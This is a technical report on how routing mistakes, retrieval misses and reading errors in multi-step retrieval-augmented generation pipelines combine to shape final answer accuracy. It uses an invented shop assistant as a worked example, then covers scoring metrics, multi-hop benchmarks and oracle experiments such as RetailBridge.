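# Error propagation in multi-step retrieval pipelines: how routing mistakes and missed documents affect the final answer

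## What is a routed retrieval pipeline, and where can it fail?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which a search program fetches passages from an external document collection and a language model uses them to write its answer. This gives the model access to information that was not in its training data. Tang, Li and colleagues point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) that a model cannot answer from a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news if it never trained on them, and that customers without access to the model's weights often cannot train it further. Replacing a document in the collection is much easier than training the model again.

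Most organisations use information from several sources. Sales figures may be in a database, rules in a folder of documents, and the latest news on the web. A routed retrieval pipeline therefore starts with a router, which chooses where or how to search for each question. The pipeline then retrieves documents, selects passages from them, and writes the answer. Each step uses the output of the previous one, so an early mistake can affect the final answer.

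### The path of one question

Suppose an online shop's assistant can search three sources: an order database, a folder of policy documents, and customer reviews. A customer asks, "How long do I have to return the headphones from my last order?" The shop's general returns page allows 30 days, but a separate page of clearance terms allows 14, and the order database lists these headphones as a clearance item. The right answer is 14 days, and finding it requires both the order record and the clearance page.

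The router receives the question, usually along with a short description of each source, and returns a list: order database, policy documents.

Retrieval works differently in each source. For the database, a language model translates the question into SQL, the standard query language for tables, and the database returns the matching row. The policy documents need a text search, so the shop has already cut them into short passages and indexed them. (*mmRAG* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores routing, retrieval and answering separately, cuts documents every 512 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one.) A keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query. A dense search turns the query and passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and ranks passages by how close their numbers are to the query's. If the database row shows that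 the headphones were a clearance item, the system can search specifically for clearance returns. When later searches depend on earlier results in this way, each search is called a hop.

The ranked list may contain dozens of passages, but only the top few go into the prompt. Xu and colleagues included three. The number is limited because models use long prompts less well than short ones and tend to miss information in the middle. Some systems reorder the list before this selection with a reranker, a slower but more accurate model. A language model, called the reader, then writes the answer from the question and the selected passages.

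The headphones example is invented, but researchers have simulated a similar shop. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated sellers and buyers, with their dealings stored in five tables and three text collections that include orders, reviews and customer inquiries. One of its 1,680 questions asks for the total revenue from orders of a seller's best-reviewed products. Answering it requires identifying the products from the reviews and then calculating the total, $20,712.52, from the order table, the only source with the necessary data.

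### Four decisions that go by the name of routing

Researchers use the word "routing" for at least four different choices.

A pipeline may first have to decide whether to search at all, because the model may already know the answer, and irrelevant passages can then do harm. *R³AG* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by including an option that retrieves nothing among the router's search methods. With Llama 3 8B as the reader, the router chose that option for 38 percent of trivia questions but only 10 percent of questions that need several documents.

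The router chooses which source to search. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a financial analyst's assistant. A question about the company's leave policy should go to the internal documents, one about yesterday's central bank announcement to a web search, and one about third-quarter revenue by region to an SQL database.

In some pipelines, the source is fixed and the router chooses how to search it. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, compared five ways of searching the roughly 240,000 articles of the Danish National Encyclopedia. These ranged from a plain dense search to a method in which a language model drafts a hypothetical answer and the system searches for articles that resemble the draft.

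A router can choose which model writes the answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) routed questions among 15 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters in *Query Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*.

Any of these routers can be a set of hand-written rules, a small trained classifier or a call to a language model. A classifier typically runs in under ten milliseconds but requires labelled training examples. A language model handles unfamiliar questions better but adds the delay of another call.

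The four routing choices fail in different ways. Picking the wrong source or wrongly skipping the search makes the needed evidence unavailable to later steps. In those steps, a bad choice of search method looks like an ordinary retrieval failure, and a bad choice of model looks like a reading failure. The choices also depend on different facts: what the model knows, where the information is stored, how the query's wording matches the index, and how well a model handles the passages it receives. A result about one kind of routing therefore may not hold for another.

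Zhang and colleagues tested routers designed for models that answer without retrieval. The best of them reached 61.17 percent accuracy on average, no better than using one model for each dataset (61.22 percent). A router that also took the retrieved documents into account reached 64.46 percent. In one of their examples, a Qwen model answered correctly only with the documents, while a Llama model answered correctly only without them. A router trained on the models' performance without documents would have wrongly picked the Llama model.

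Zhao and colleagues found that two earlier routers for choosing a search method did worse than no routing. With these routers, 39.1 and 38.1 percent of answers matched exactly, against 41.3 percent when every question went to the single best search method. The weaker router was designed to rank documents, without regard to how well the reader, the model that answers from them, could use them. Zhao and colleagues trained their own router with Llama 3 8B as the reader, and it beat the best fixed choice per dataset by 1.5 points. When they switched the reader to Qwen3-8B without retraining the router, it fell half a point below that choice. These models are all well behind the current generation, so the sizes of the gaps may not last, but the reason for them does not depend on the models' age.

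### One wrong answer, three causes

In the rest of this report, a *misroute* is a routing decision that leaves out a source needed for the answer. A *retrieval miss* occurs when the pipeline searches the right source but doesn't return a needed document. A *reading error* occurs when the reader has the evidence in its prompt but still gives a wrong answer. Any of these failures can produce the same wrong answer to the headphones question.

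| What goes wrong | What the reader receives | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Order record, clearance terms | 14 days |
| Misroute: the router picks orders and reviews, and leaves out the policy documents | Order record, a review by a customer who "had 30 days to send them back" | 30 days |
| Retrieval miss: the router picks the right sources, but the search returns only the general returns page | Order record, general returns page | 30 days |
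| Reading error: both policy pages arrive, and the reader applies the general rule | Order record, general returns page, clearance terms | 30 days |

The selection step can produce the same result if the search ranks the clearance page ninth and the prompt has room for only five. Studies that look only at the passages in the prompt count this loss as a retrieval miss.

The customer gets the same sentence in each case, but each failure needs a different fix. A better search index would not fix the misroute, because the pipeline never searched the policy documents, and the reading error would remain even with a better router.

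Misroutes are less clear-cut in practice than in the table, because the same fact often appears in several sources. Xu and colleagues pooled six question sets and had language models grade passages from all of them for relevance. One set was written for a database of linked facts, but 69 percent of its questions also had at least partly relevant passages in a collection of Wikipedia text. A router that sends one of these questions to Wikipedia misses the intended source but may still find the answer.

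The router gets no signal when it chooses the wrong source. The search ranks whatever that source contains and returns the top results, unless the designer has set a cut-off. In the shop, a search of the reviews will always find something about headphones and returns. The reader then turns the passages into a fluent reply, as it was trained to do. Tang and colleagues write of routing and query rewriting that "neither can observe its own error". An error in either shows up as a weaker answer, with no trace of where it arose. To learn whether a routing decision was wrong, the system would have to run the path it did not take, and routers are usually used to avoid that extra computation.

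*Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (2026) describes a catalog whose router looks for application names in the question and narrows the search to the ones it recognises. The router was almost perfect on questions that followed a template and named the application. On paraphrased English questions, it recognised a name seven times, and all seven were false matches. Each time, the routing step discarded documents that an unrestricted search had already found. The developers could see this because they also ran the unrestricted search for comparison, but a user would have seen only the answer.

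Some systems make it clear when a search finds nothing. The Danish encyclopedia's assistant, for example, declines to answer when its search returns no relevant documents. But this doesn't help when the search returns the wrong page, as in the headphones example.

### How researchers score each step

A score for the final answer alone doesn't show whether the reader ignored the evidence or never received it. Researchers therefore score the search separately, against *gold evidence*, the passages that a benchmark's annotators marked as needed.

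*Recall at k* is the share of needed documents found among the first k results:

recall at k = (needed documents among the first k results) ÷ (all needed documents)

*Complete coverage* is the share of questions for which the system found every needed document. The two can differ widely. Suppose 100 questions need two documents each. A system that always finds exactly one has a recall of 50 percent and a complete coverage of zero. A system that finds both for half the questions and neither for the rest has 50 percent on both measures, and is far more useful. A third measure, *hits at k*, is laxer still: one relevant result among the first k is enough. (Definitions deserve a second look here. Xu and colleagues define hits at k as a proportion of questions, but report values above 3, which look like counts of relevant passages.)

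In the headphones example, recall is one half whether the failure is a misroute or a retrieval miss, because the pipeline retrieves the order record either way. Recall can reveal the reading error, since it is perfect while the answer is wrong, but it cannot distinguish a misroute from a retrieval miss. Telling those two apart requires a record of the sources searched or an oracle experiment, which replaces one step with a perfect version.

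For the answers, two measures go back to *SQuAD* (2016), a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". *Exact match* is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer):

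F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts, and the final score is the average over all questions. Exact match penalizes harmless differences. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the answer is "monsoon trough", exact match is 0, while precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. People scored only 77.0 percent exact match on SQuAD, compared with 86.8 percent F1, mostly because of such differences. But F1 can give partial credit to wrong answers. If the reference is "14 days", the wrong answer "30 days" scores 0.5 because one of its two words matches.

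Neither measure works for longer answers, so researchers increasingly ask another language model to judge them, with or without a reference answer. Hussain and Nielbo had Qwen3-32B rate each answer from 1 to 5 on whether the retrieved sources supported it and whether it addressed the question, then averaged the two ratings. Neither rating measures whether the answer is true, so "30 days", written from the general returns page, could do well on both. A system that declined to answer for lack of documents would get the minimum score of 1. Judge scores from different studies are comparable only if the judges were given the same instructions and material.

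### Three multi-hop benchmarks

Much of the evidence on error propagation comes from three sets of questions that need more than one document.

- **HotpotQA**: Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, had crowd workers write about 113,000 questions, each on a pair of Wikipedia paragraphs, which either link two facts through a shared person or thing or compare two of a kind.
- **2WikiMultiHopQA**: Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated 192,606 questions from templates, using Wikipedia and the fact database Wikidata, with two or four gold paragraphs and an annotated chain of reasoning for each.
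- **MuSiQue**: Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, joined single-step questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, chosen so that each hop needs the answer to the one before.

"What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" is a three-hop question from MuSiQue. Answering it requires finding that Giles died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. *ConRAG* (2026) reports that 1,252 of the 2,417 answerable questions in MuSiQue's validation set have two hops, 760 have three and 405 have four.

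How a study uses these sets can determine whether retrieval misses are possible. In HotpotQA's *distractor* setting, the reader gets the two gold paragraphs mixed with eight distractors, passages that look relevant but do not support the answer, so a retrieval miss is impossible. In the *full wiki* setting, the system has to find the paragraphs among more than five million. The 2018 baseline of Yang and colleagues scored 45.5 percent exact match in the distractor setting and 25.2 percent in the full wiki setting.

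The sets also differ in how much a missed document harms the final answer. Trivedi and colleagues give a HotpotQA question that asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A system should first find out that the author is Kurt Vonnegut, but the paragraphs supplied with the question mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so it can skip that step and still answer correctly. To build MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues removed the earlier answer from each later question and discarded pairs that a trained model could still solve. No such filter removes what newer models have memorised. All three sets use Wikipedia text older than the models now tested on them, and some correct answers are closed-book, meaning that the model gives them from its training regardless of what the search returned.

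## How do errors at successive stages combine in the final accuracy?

An early mistake does not always produce a wrong answer, so accuracy depends on how often each step fails and how often the reader still answers correctly after a failure. Five rates describe these effects. The last column gives invented values for the online shop's assistant.

| Rate | Meaning | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| r | Share of questions for which the router picks every needed source | 0.85 |
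| s | Share of those questions for which the search finds all the needed evidence | 0.60 |
| g | Accuracy when the reader has the evidence | 0.90 |
| m | Accuracy after a retrieval miss | 0.20 |
| w | Accuracy after a misroute | 0.15 |

Every question falls into one of three groups. The pipeline finds the evidence (a share r·s of all questions), searches the right sources but misses it (r·(1 − s)), or misroutes the question (1 − r). Multiplying each share by the accuracy in its group and adding the results gives the overall accuracy A:

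A = r[s·g + (1 − s)·m] + (1 − r)·w

For 2,000 questions to the shop, the sum looks like this:

| Group | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence found | 1,020 | 918 |
| Retrieval miss | 680 | 136 |
| Misroute | 300 | 45 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,099 (55%) |

The formula is exact if each rate is measured on the group it describes. The search rate s, for example, must be measured only on correctly routed questions. Using rates measured on other questions, or using the formula to predict the effect of a repair, requires assumptions.

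### When is accuracy the product of the stage scores?

A common shortcut is to multiply the stage scores. For the shop, 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.90 gives 46 percent. This is the formula with m and w set to zero, so it leaves out the 181 correct answers the assistant gave without the full evidence.

*Decide Then Retrieve* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that a model cannot answer correctly from wrong passages. Accuracy with retrieval is then the probability of retrieving the right passages times the probability of answering correctly from them. The paper concludes that a system should search only if this product exceeds the model's accuracy without retrieval.

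In some pipelines, later steps cannot succeed after an earlier one fails. *Planner-as-Router* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) describes a system that splits a task into steps and assigns a small, medium or large model to each. If a step fails, the system skips the steps that depend on it and records them as failed too. But this only works for failures that the system detects, and a search of the wrong source may go unnoticed because it usually returns something.

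In *Unraveling and Mitigating Retriever Inconsistencies in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) give a formula that keeps m. They divide reading errors into extracting the wrong part of a good document and giving an answer that is not in the document. If the document lacks the correct answer, the model may still produce it, which they call a "lucky guess". In the notation used here, their formula for a system without random choices is s·g + (1 − s)·m, the part in square brackets. The formula holds if each question needs a single search and has only one correct answer, apart from differences in wording. Without the second condition, an answer missing from a good document could still be right.

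Von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, measured the terms for 27 combinations of dataset, search method and reader. Their pipelines had no router, so r is 1. They counted retrieval as successful only if the five retrieved passages included all the annotated paragraphs, and they told the readers to say when the passages did not contain the answer. The table below shows the results for Gemma3 12B, using a search that combines keywords and dense vectors, on FEVER (claims to label as supported or refuted), HotpotQA and Natural Questions (real Google queries). Both g and m count a refusal to answer as a wrong answer.

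| Dataset | s | g | m | Product s·g | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 65.5% | 94.3% | 71.3% | 61.7% | 86.4% |
| HotpotQA | 20.7% | 59.5% | 24.2% | 12.3% | 31.5% |
| Natural Questions | 34.8% | 48.7% | 14.9% | 16.9% | 26.7% |

On HotpotQA, the product is well under half of the measured accuracy, because about 61 percent of the correct answers came from questions for which the search had missed at least one of the two gold paragraphs. Gemma3 12B is small and far from the current best model, but the product would also underestimate the accuracy of any other reader whose m is well above zero.

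The gap matters for the rule in *Decide Then Retrieve*. A model with a closed-book accuracy of 20 percent on these HotpotQA questions would skip the search if it followed the product, which is 12.3 percent, although searching would give 31.5. The correct comparison is between closed-book accuracy and s·g + (1 − s)·m. (The system that Chen and colleagues built does not calculate the product. It searches when the model is unsure of its closed-book answer.)

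The value of m also averages over cases with very different accuracy. Gemma3 answered about 31 percent of the questions correctly when the search found one of the two HotpotQA paragraphs, and about 8 percent when it found neither. The average of 24 percent depends on how often each case occurs. A better search that found one paragraph where it previously found neither would therefore raise m and leave s unchanged. A study that recorded only complete coverage would attribute this improvement to the reader rather than the search.

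### What is a repair worth?

The formula can also estimate the effect of making a step perfect. Perfect routing sets r to 1, and perfect retrieval in the right source sets s to 1.

| Repair | Correct answers out of 2,000 | Accuracy | Gain in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,099 | 55% | – |
| Perfect routing | 1,240 | 62% | 141 |
| Perfect retrieval in the right source | 1,575 | 79% | 476 |
| Both | 1,800 | 90% | 701 |

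The separate gains add up to 617 answers, but the two repairs together gain 701. The other 84 come from questions that need both. The router misroutes 300 questions, and for 40 percent of them, or 120, the search would miss the evidence even in the right source. Better routing alone only turns these 120 misroutes into retrieval misses. Better retrieval alone does nothing for them, because the pipeline is searching somewhere else. With both repairs, their accuracy rises by a further g − m, or 70 points, which is 84 answers. As a share of all questions, this extra gain is

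(1 − r)(1 − s)(g − m) = 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.042

The loss attributed to routing therefore depends on the order in which the developers fix the steps. Fixing routing first appears to add 141 correct answers, or 7 percentage points, while fixing it after retrieval adds 225, or 11 points. Both figures are valid, but a team that can make only one repair needs the first, while a team that already has a near-perfect search index needs the second. A study that reports a single number for "the loss due to routing" should specify how well the other steps were working.

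The gain from perfect routing depends just as much on w. It equals (1 − r)[s·g + (1 − s)·m − w], so it grows with the difference in accuracy between the right source and the wrong one. If the shop's other sources repeated enough of the policy for w to be 0.50, perfect routing would gain less than 2 points, even though the current router's error rate would be the same.

Joint gains of this kind also occur in real systems. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied a program that captioned images in three steps: detecting objects and activities, writing candidate captions, and ranking them. They paid people to correct the output of each step, then ran the rest of the program on the corrected version. Without corrections, 57.8 percent of the captions were satisfactory. Correcting one step at a time added 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points. Correcting all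 three together added 29.1 points, more than the 27.5-point sum of the separate gains.

But they also found that some corrections made captions worse. In one picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After people removed the computer from the list, the caption got worse because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and described a person instead. Correcting only the detected activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 57.1 percent. The formula does not account for this, since it treats g as fixed while s changes. In a retrieval pipeline, a search that finds more evidence by returning more passages may likewise lower g.

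*On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats a system as a network of steps and bounds the error of each step by a function of the errors in its inputs, which may be their sum, maximum or minimum. The analysis covers one fixed task at a time, so it needs no assumption about probabilities, but someone has to work out the right function for every step. In one of the paper's tasks, a model looks for a passcode in a long text split into chunks. The model overlooks the passcode more often when the chunks are long, but shorter chunks are more numerous and give it more chances to report a false passcode from a chunk that contains none. Llama 3 8B made both mistakes and did best with chunks of medium length.

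Repairs to the same step tend to interact in the opposite way. Suppose the shop's search misses 680 questions, and a reranker and a better index would each recover half of them. If they recover the same half, using both is no better than using one. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, found a large shortfall of this kind. They measured retrieval by NDCG@10, which rises when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. The three changes that helped most on their own should together have raised it by 47 percent, but a pipeline with all three raised it by 17 percent. Across 17 combinations, the shortfall ranged from 7 to 72 percent, with a median of 41.

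Their explanation is that the techniques partly do the same job. This is plausible, although the combined pipeline also differed from the baseline in other ways, and the retrieval test had only 93 questions. They also measured faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. They predicted that changes to several steps would raise it by 28 percent, and the best full pipeline raised it by 32 percent. But a faithful answer can still be wrong, so this result is not direct evidence about g or A.

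### Misrouted questions may be harder than average

The estimate of 7 points for perfect routing assumes that the 300 misrouted questions, if sent to the right source, would be answered with the same 62 percent accuracy as the 1,700 questions that the router handled correctly. However, a vague or unusually worded question may cause errors in routing, search and reading alike.

Suppose only 40 percent of the misrouted questions would be answered correctly if they were sent to the right source. Perfect routing would then raise the number of correct answers among them from 45 to 120, instead of 186. The overall gain would be 75 answers, or 3.75 points, about half of the original estimate. The developers can't tell from the pipeline's ordinary records which estimate is right, because the formula fits the 1,099 correct answers equally well in both cases. They would have to send the misrouted questions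 to the right source and count the correct answers.

The same problem affects estimates of accuracy under perfect retrieval. With the HotpotQA figures above, setting s to 1 gives a predicted accuracy of 59.5 percent for Gemma3. That value of g comes from the 21 percent of questions for which the search found both paragraphs, and those questions may well be easier to answer too.

In *π-CoT* (2025), a language model turns a question into a small logic program and fills it with facts from retrieved passages. *π-CoT* reports that on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, a fact the program needed was missing more than four times as often when the search had missed the gold passages. The paper calls this a strong association, not a controlled causal effect, because retrieval success "is not randomly assigned". The same caution applies to any comparison of accuracy with and without the evidence, unless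 the researchers changed the evidence and kept the questions the same.

If the same questions tend to be hard at every step, multiplying scores from separate tests gives too low a result. Suppose the shop's developers test the search on all 2,000 questions with the right sources given. In the example with harder misrouted questions, the search would find the evidence for 60 percent of the 1,700 easier questions but only about 29 percent of the other 300 (if g and m are the same for both), or 55 percent overall. Multiplying this by the router's 85 percent gives 47 percent, but the pipeline actually finds the evidence for 51 percent of questions. The product is too low because many misrouted questions would also fail at the search step, and multiplying counts some of those failures twice.

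### Several documents and repeated searches

The same issue arises within a single step when a question needs several documents. Suppose each question needs three, and the search finds each of them 90 percent of the time. This 90 percent recall doesn't determine how often the search finds all three, which also depends on how the misses overlap. If the misses are independent, it finds all three for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent of questions. If the misses always fall on the same questions, it finds all three for 90 percent. If no two misses fall on the same question, 30 percent of questions lose a document, and it finds all three for the other 70 percent.

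Adding the error rates of the stages gives an upper limit on the combined error however the errors overlap, which makes the sum useful for guarantees. *TRAQ* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses a retriever that returns a set of passages containing the relevant one with a chosen probability, and a reader that returns a set of answers for each passage. If each stage's set fails at most 5 percent of the time, the combined set lacks a correct answer at most 10 percent of the time. The guarantee also requires that the test questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions, that the relevant passage be among the top results (20 in the experiments), and that a correct answer be among the model's samples (30). The experiments included only questions that met the last two conditions. *A Statistical Framework for Data-dependent Retrieval-Augmented Models* (2024) shows that, under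 its assumptions, the joint error of a retriever and reader trained together is at most on the order of the sum of their separate errors.

The figures in *The RAT* allow a rough check of whether misses are independent, because every HotpotQA question has exactly two gold paragraphs. With the combined search, von Däniken and colleagues found both paragraphs for 20.7 percent of questions and one for 56.5 percent, so average recall was 48.9 percent. If misses were independent and both paragraphs were equally easy to find, the search would have found both for 0.489², or 23.9 percent, of questions. The same calculation predicts 23.0 percent for keyword search, which achieved 21.8, and 15.0 percent for dense search, which achieved 15.1. Misses evidently did not fall on the same questions often enough to raise these rates noticeably above the predictions. This does not prove independence, because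 if one paragraph is usually easier to find than the other, squaring the average recall gives too high a prediction, which could hide some overlap between the misses.

When each step needs the previous result, the exact success rate of the whole chain can be calculated without assuming that the steps are independent. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the chance that the first step succeeds by the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. Suppose each of three steps succeeds 90 percent of the time on average, but the second and third succeed 95 percent of the time when the earlier steps have succeeded. The chain then succeeds in 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 81 percent, of cases, whereas assuming independence would give 73 percent. If the error rate is at most ε at every step, the paper's simplified formula gives a success rate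 of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ for n steps. The paper counts a chain as successful only if every intermediate result is right, so the product can be lower than the actual accuracy when a system reaches correct answers by a shortcut.

Singh and colleagues suggest measuring dependence by dividing the observed failure rate by the rate expected if misses were independent. In the three-document example, the expected rate is 27 percent of questions, so the ratio would be about 0.4 if all misses coincided and 1.1 if none did. Weak evidence from a small pilot also led them to hypothesize that cheaper models may compound errors in multi-step tasks, which they leave for later work to test.

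Overlapping failures reduce accuracy when a system can search again after a failed attempt, because later searches tend to fail on the same questions. In an appendix, *SagaScale* (2026), a benchmark of questions about whole novels, analyses a model that can keep searching until it is ready to answer. The analysis assumes that the outcome of each search is independent of the earlier ones. For example, if every search leads to a correct answer 30 percent of the time, a wrong answer 10 percent of the time and another search otherwise, a model with no search limit ends up with the correct answer in 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10), or 75 percent of cases. But if the remaining 60 percent are questions that the search can never resolve, accuracy stays at 30 percent. Real systems probably fall between these extremes, because a reworded query sometimes helps.

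*C-RAG* (2024), which derives upper limits on a system's risk of bad output, models the number of relevant retrieved examples as binomial, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, and uses this to bound the average number. Clustering of misses doesn't change that average, but it does change the chance of finding nothing relevant. If each of five results has a 50 percent chance of being relevant, the average is 2.5 either way, but the chance that none is relevant is 3 percent if they are independent and 50 percent if they are all relevant or all irrelevant together.

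Li and colleagues' work on lucky guesses also shows that different search methods often fail on the same questions. They compared 15 ways of supplying documents to a reader. With ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) as the reader on Natural Questions, the best method supplied ten Wikipedia passages and led to 62.2 percent correct answers, while the weakest supplied a single web result and led to 54.0 percent. If the two had failed independently, the weaker method would have answered 54 percent of the questions that the better one got wrong, but it answered only 26 percent of them.

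## How does an oracle experiment separate routing error from retrieval error?

The shop's developers could use an oracle experiment to measure how many more answers would be correct with better routing. They would replace the router's output with the sources that annotators marked as correct, leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged, and count the correct answers again. Other oracle designs use hindsight instead of annotations, but a deployed system has neither.

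### Three runs on the same questions

The experiment needs questions for which annotators have marked both the needed sources and the needed passages. It then takes three runs:

1. Run the pipeline as it is, and record each answer, the sources the router chose and the passages in the prompt.
2. Give the search the gold sources instead of the router's choice, and rerun everything after the router. This is the *gold-source oracle*.
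3. Skip the search, and hand the reader the gold evidence. This is the *gold-evidence condition*.

The model, the prompts and the search index stay the same. With the invented rates from the last section, the shop's results would look like this:

| Run | What can still fail | Accuracy | Gain over the previous run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline as it is | Routing, search, reading | 55% | – |
| Gold sources | Search, reading | 62% | 7 points (misroutes) |
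| Gold evidence | Reading | 90% | 28 points (retrieval misses) |

The last 10 points are reading errors, plus any questions with a wrong reference answer or a grading mistake. In the earlier notation, the three runs measure A, s·g + (1 − s)·m, and g. Every run uses all 2,000 questions, so the comparison isn't skewed by the fact that questions with successful searches may be easier to begin with. If the misrouted questions are harder, as in the earlier example, the second run will score 59 percent instead of 62.

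Perfect routing adds 7 points with the current search. It would add 11 if the search were also perfect, but measuring that gain requires a fourth run. In this run, the developers give the reader the gold passages only for questions where the router chose the right sources, and they leave the misrouted questions unchanged. The result is 79 percent, compared with 90 percent in the gold-evidence condition.

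It also helps to count how many answers became correct and how many became wrong. A net gain of 140 correct answers could come from 140 that became correct, or from 240 that became correct and 100 that became wrong. The second pattern would suggest that the gold labels sometimes route questions away from a source that was working.

### From database selection to language models

Researchers ran experiments of this kind long before language models wrote the answers. In federated search, a program chooses which of several databases to search, sends them the query, and merges the results. Powell, French and colleagues (2000), in *The Impact of Database Selection on Distributed Searching*, split about 691,000 news articles, patents and other documents into 236 databases by publisher and month. They used 100 queries for which assessors had already marked the relevant documents.

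One set of runs ranked the databases with CORI, a method that compares the query with the words in each database. Another used the assessors' judgements as an "oracle for selection" and ranked the databases by how many relevant documents they held. When the program searched only the top two databases, 46.4 percent of its first ten results were relevant with CORI and 61.3 percent with the oracle. With 20 databases, the figures were 55.5 and 67.3 percent. A single index of all the documents reached 60.0 percent, so searching only well-chosen databases could beat searching everything, although CORI did not choose well enough to do so.

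Powell and colleagues also noted that their oracle chose databases by the location of the relevant documents, without accounting for how well the search would rank them, so a different choice might have produced better results.

In 2003, Moldovan, Paşca and colleagues examined a question-answering system of ten modules in *Performance Issues and Error Analysis in an Open-Domain Question Answering System*. For each wrong answer, they used the system's internal traces to attribute the error to the earliest module that had prevented a correct answer. The module that identified the type of answer required caused 36.4 percent of the errors. For instance, it misclassified "In what area of the world was the Six Day War fought?" as a request for a quantity, so the later modules searched for numbers.

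The share of errors attributed to retrieval depends on which steps the analyst counts as retrieval. The retrieval module caused only 1.6 percent of errors, but the two modules that chose the search terms and added synonyms caused 34.6 percent. If all three had been counted as a single retrieval step, that step would have accounted for more than a third of errors.

Tracing each wrong answer to the first step that failed doesn't show how many wrong answers repairing that step would remove. Tracing would attribute 255 of the shop's 901 wrong answers, or 28 percent, to the router. Perfect routing would remove only 141 of them, because the search or the reader would fail on many of the rest. To measure the effect of a repair, the developers have to correct the step and rerun the later ones, as Nushi and colleagues did with their image-captioning program.

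*Adaptive-RAG* (2024) extended oracle experiments to routers for language models. Its classifier estimates how complex a question is, which determines whether the system answers without searching, searches once, or alternates between searching and reasoning. The paper also reports an ideal version with an "oracle classifier". Unlike a gold-source oracle, which replaces the choice of source, this oracle replaces the choice of method.

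### RetailBridge: which step fails in a simulated shop?

RetailBridge (Choi and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark set in a simulated shop, with gold annotations for each step of the pipeline. It has five tables with 49,718 rows in total and three text collections with 43,140 documents in total. Language models wrote questions that a single source can answer, then linked them into longer ones by replacing a name or a number with a description that the system has to resolve. The 240 Level-1 questions have one step, the 720 Level-2 questions have two, and the 720 Level-3 questions have three. Some questions need only SQL queries, some need only text searches, and some need both. Three annotators reviewed every question, and the benchmark includes only those that all three approved.

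The system under test, RetailRAG, gives a language model a summary of the sources. For complex questions, the model writes a plan that names a source and a query for each step and shows which steps need earlier results. The system then carries out the plan and tries to repair steps that fail.

One Level-2 text question asks what a seller, Ashley X., told a buyer, Gabriel Z., about the cost of returning a certain product. It describes the product only as the subject of an earlier inquiry between two other people, Beth A. and Steven C. Both steps search the customer inquiries. Choi and colleagues ran four oracle conditions, which for this question would supply the following:

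- **Gold sources:** the instruction to search the inquiry texts at each step.
- **Gold plan:** the two steps, first to identify the product and then to find Ashley's statement about it.
- **Gold intermediate answers:** the name of the product.
- **Gold evidence:** the relevant text from both conversations.

The table shows the percentage of answers that a language-model judge marked correct.

| Questions | RetailRAG | Gold sources | Gold plan | Gold intermediate answers | Gold evidence |
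|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, SQL | 85.7 | 86.7 | 87.6 | – | 97.1 |
| Level 1, text | 62.5 | 63.3 | 75.0 | – | 99.0 |
| Level 2, SQL | 56.1 | 52.7 | 69.0 | 46.9 | 97.5 |
| Level 2, text | 40.0 | 43.8 | 32.9 | 44.2 | 99.2 |
| Level 2, both | 46.4 | 49.0 | 61.1 | 61.9 | 99.2 |
| Level 3, SQL | 38.1 | 39.3 | 59.4 | 50.2 | 98.3 |
| Level 3, text | 22.1 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 43.3 | 97.1 |
| Level 3, both | 25.5 | 27.2 | 44.4 | 46.9 | 98.7 |

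The model behind the oracle results is unnamed but was probably gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025. The first column of the results averages 47.5 percent at Level 2 and 28.6 percent at Level 3, close to the 47.4 and 28.5 percent in the first of five runs with gpt-oss-120b. On the full benchmark, that model answered 43 percent of all questions correctly, while the best of the ten models tested, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.4, answered about 51 percent. All ten are behind the current generation.

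Each condition is a separate repair to RetailRAG, so its column should be compared with RetailRAG's rather than with the neighbouring column. RetailRAG answered 53 of the roughly 240 Level-3 text questions correctly. This rose to 64 with gold sources, 60 with the gold plan, 104 with gold intermediate answers and 233 with gold evidence. Across the whole benchmark, gold sources raised accuracy by only about 1.6 points, while gold evidence raised it to about 98 percent.

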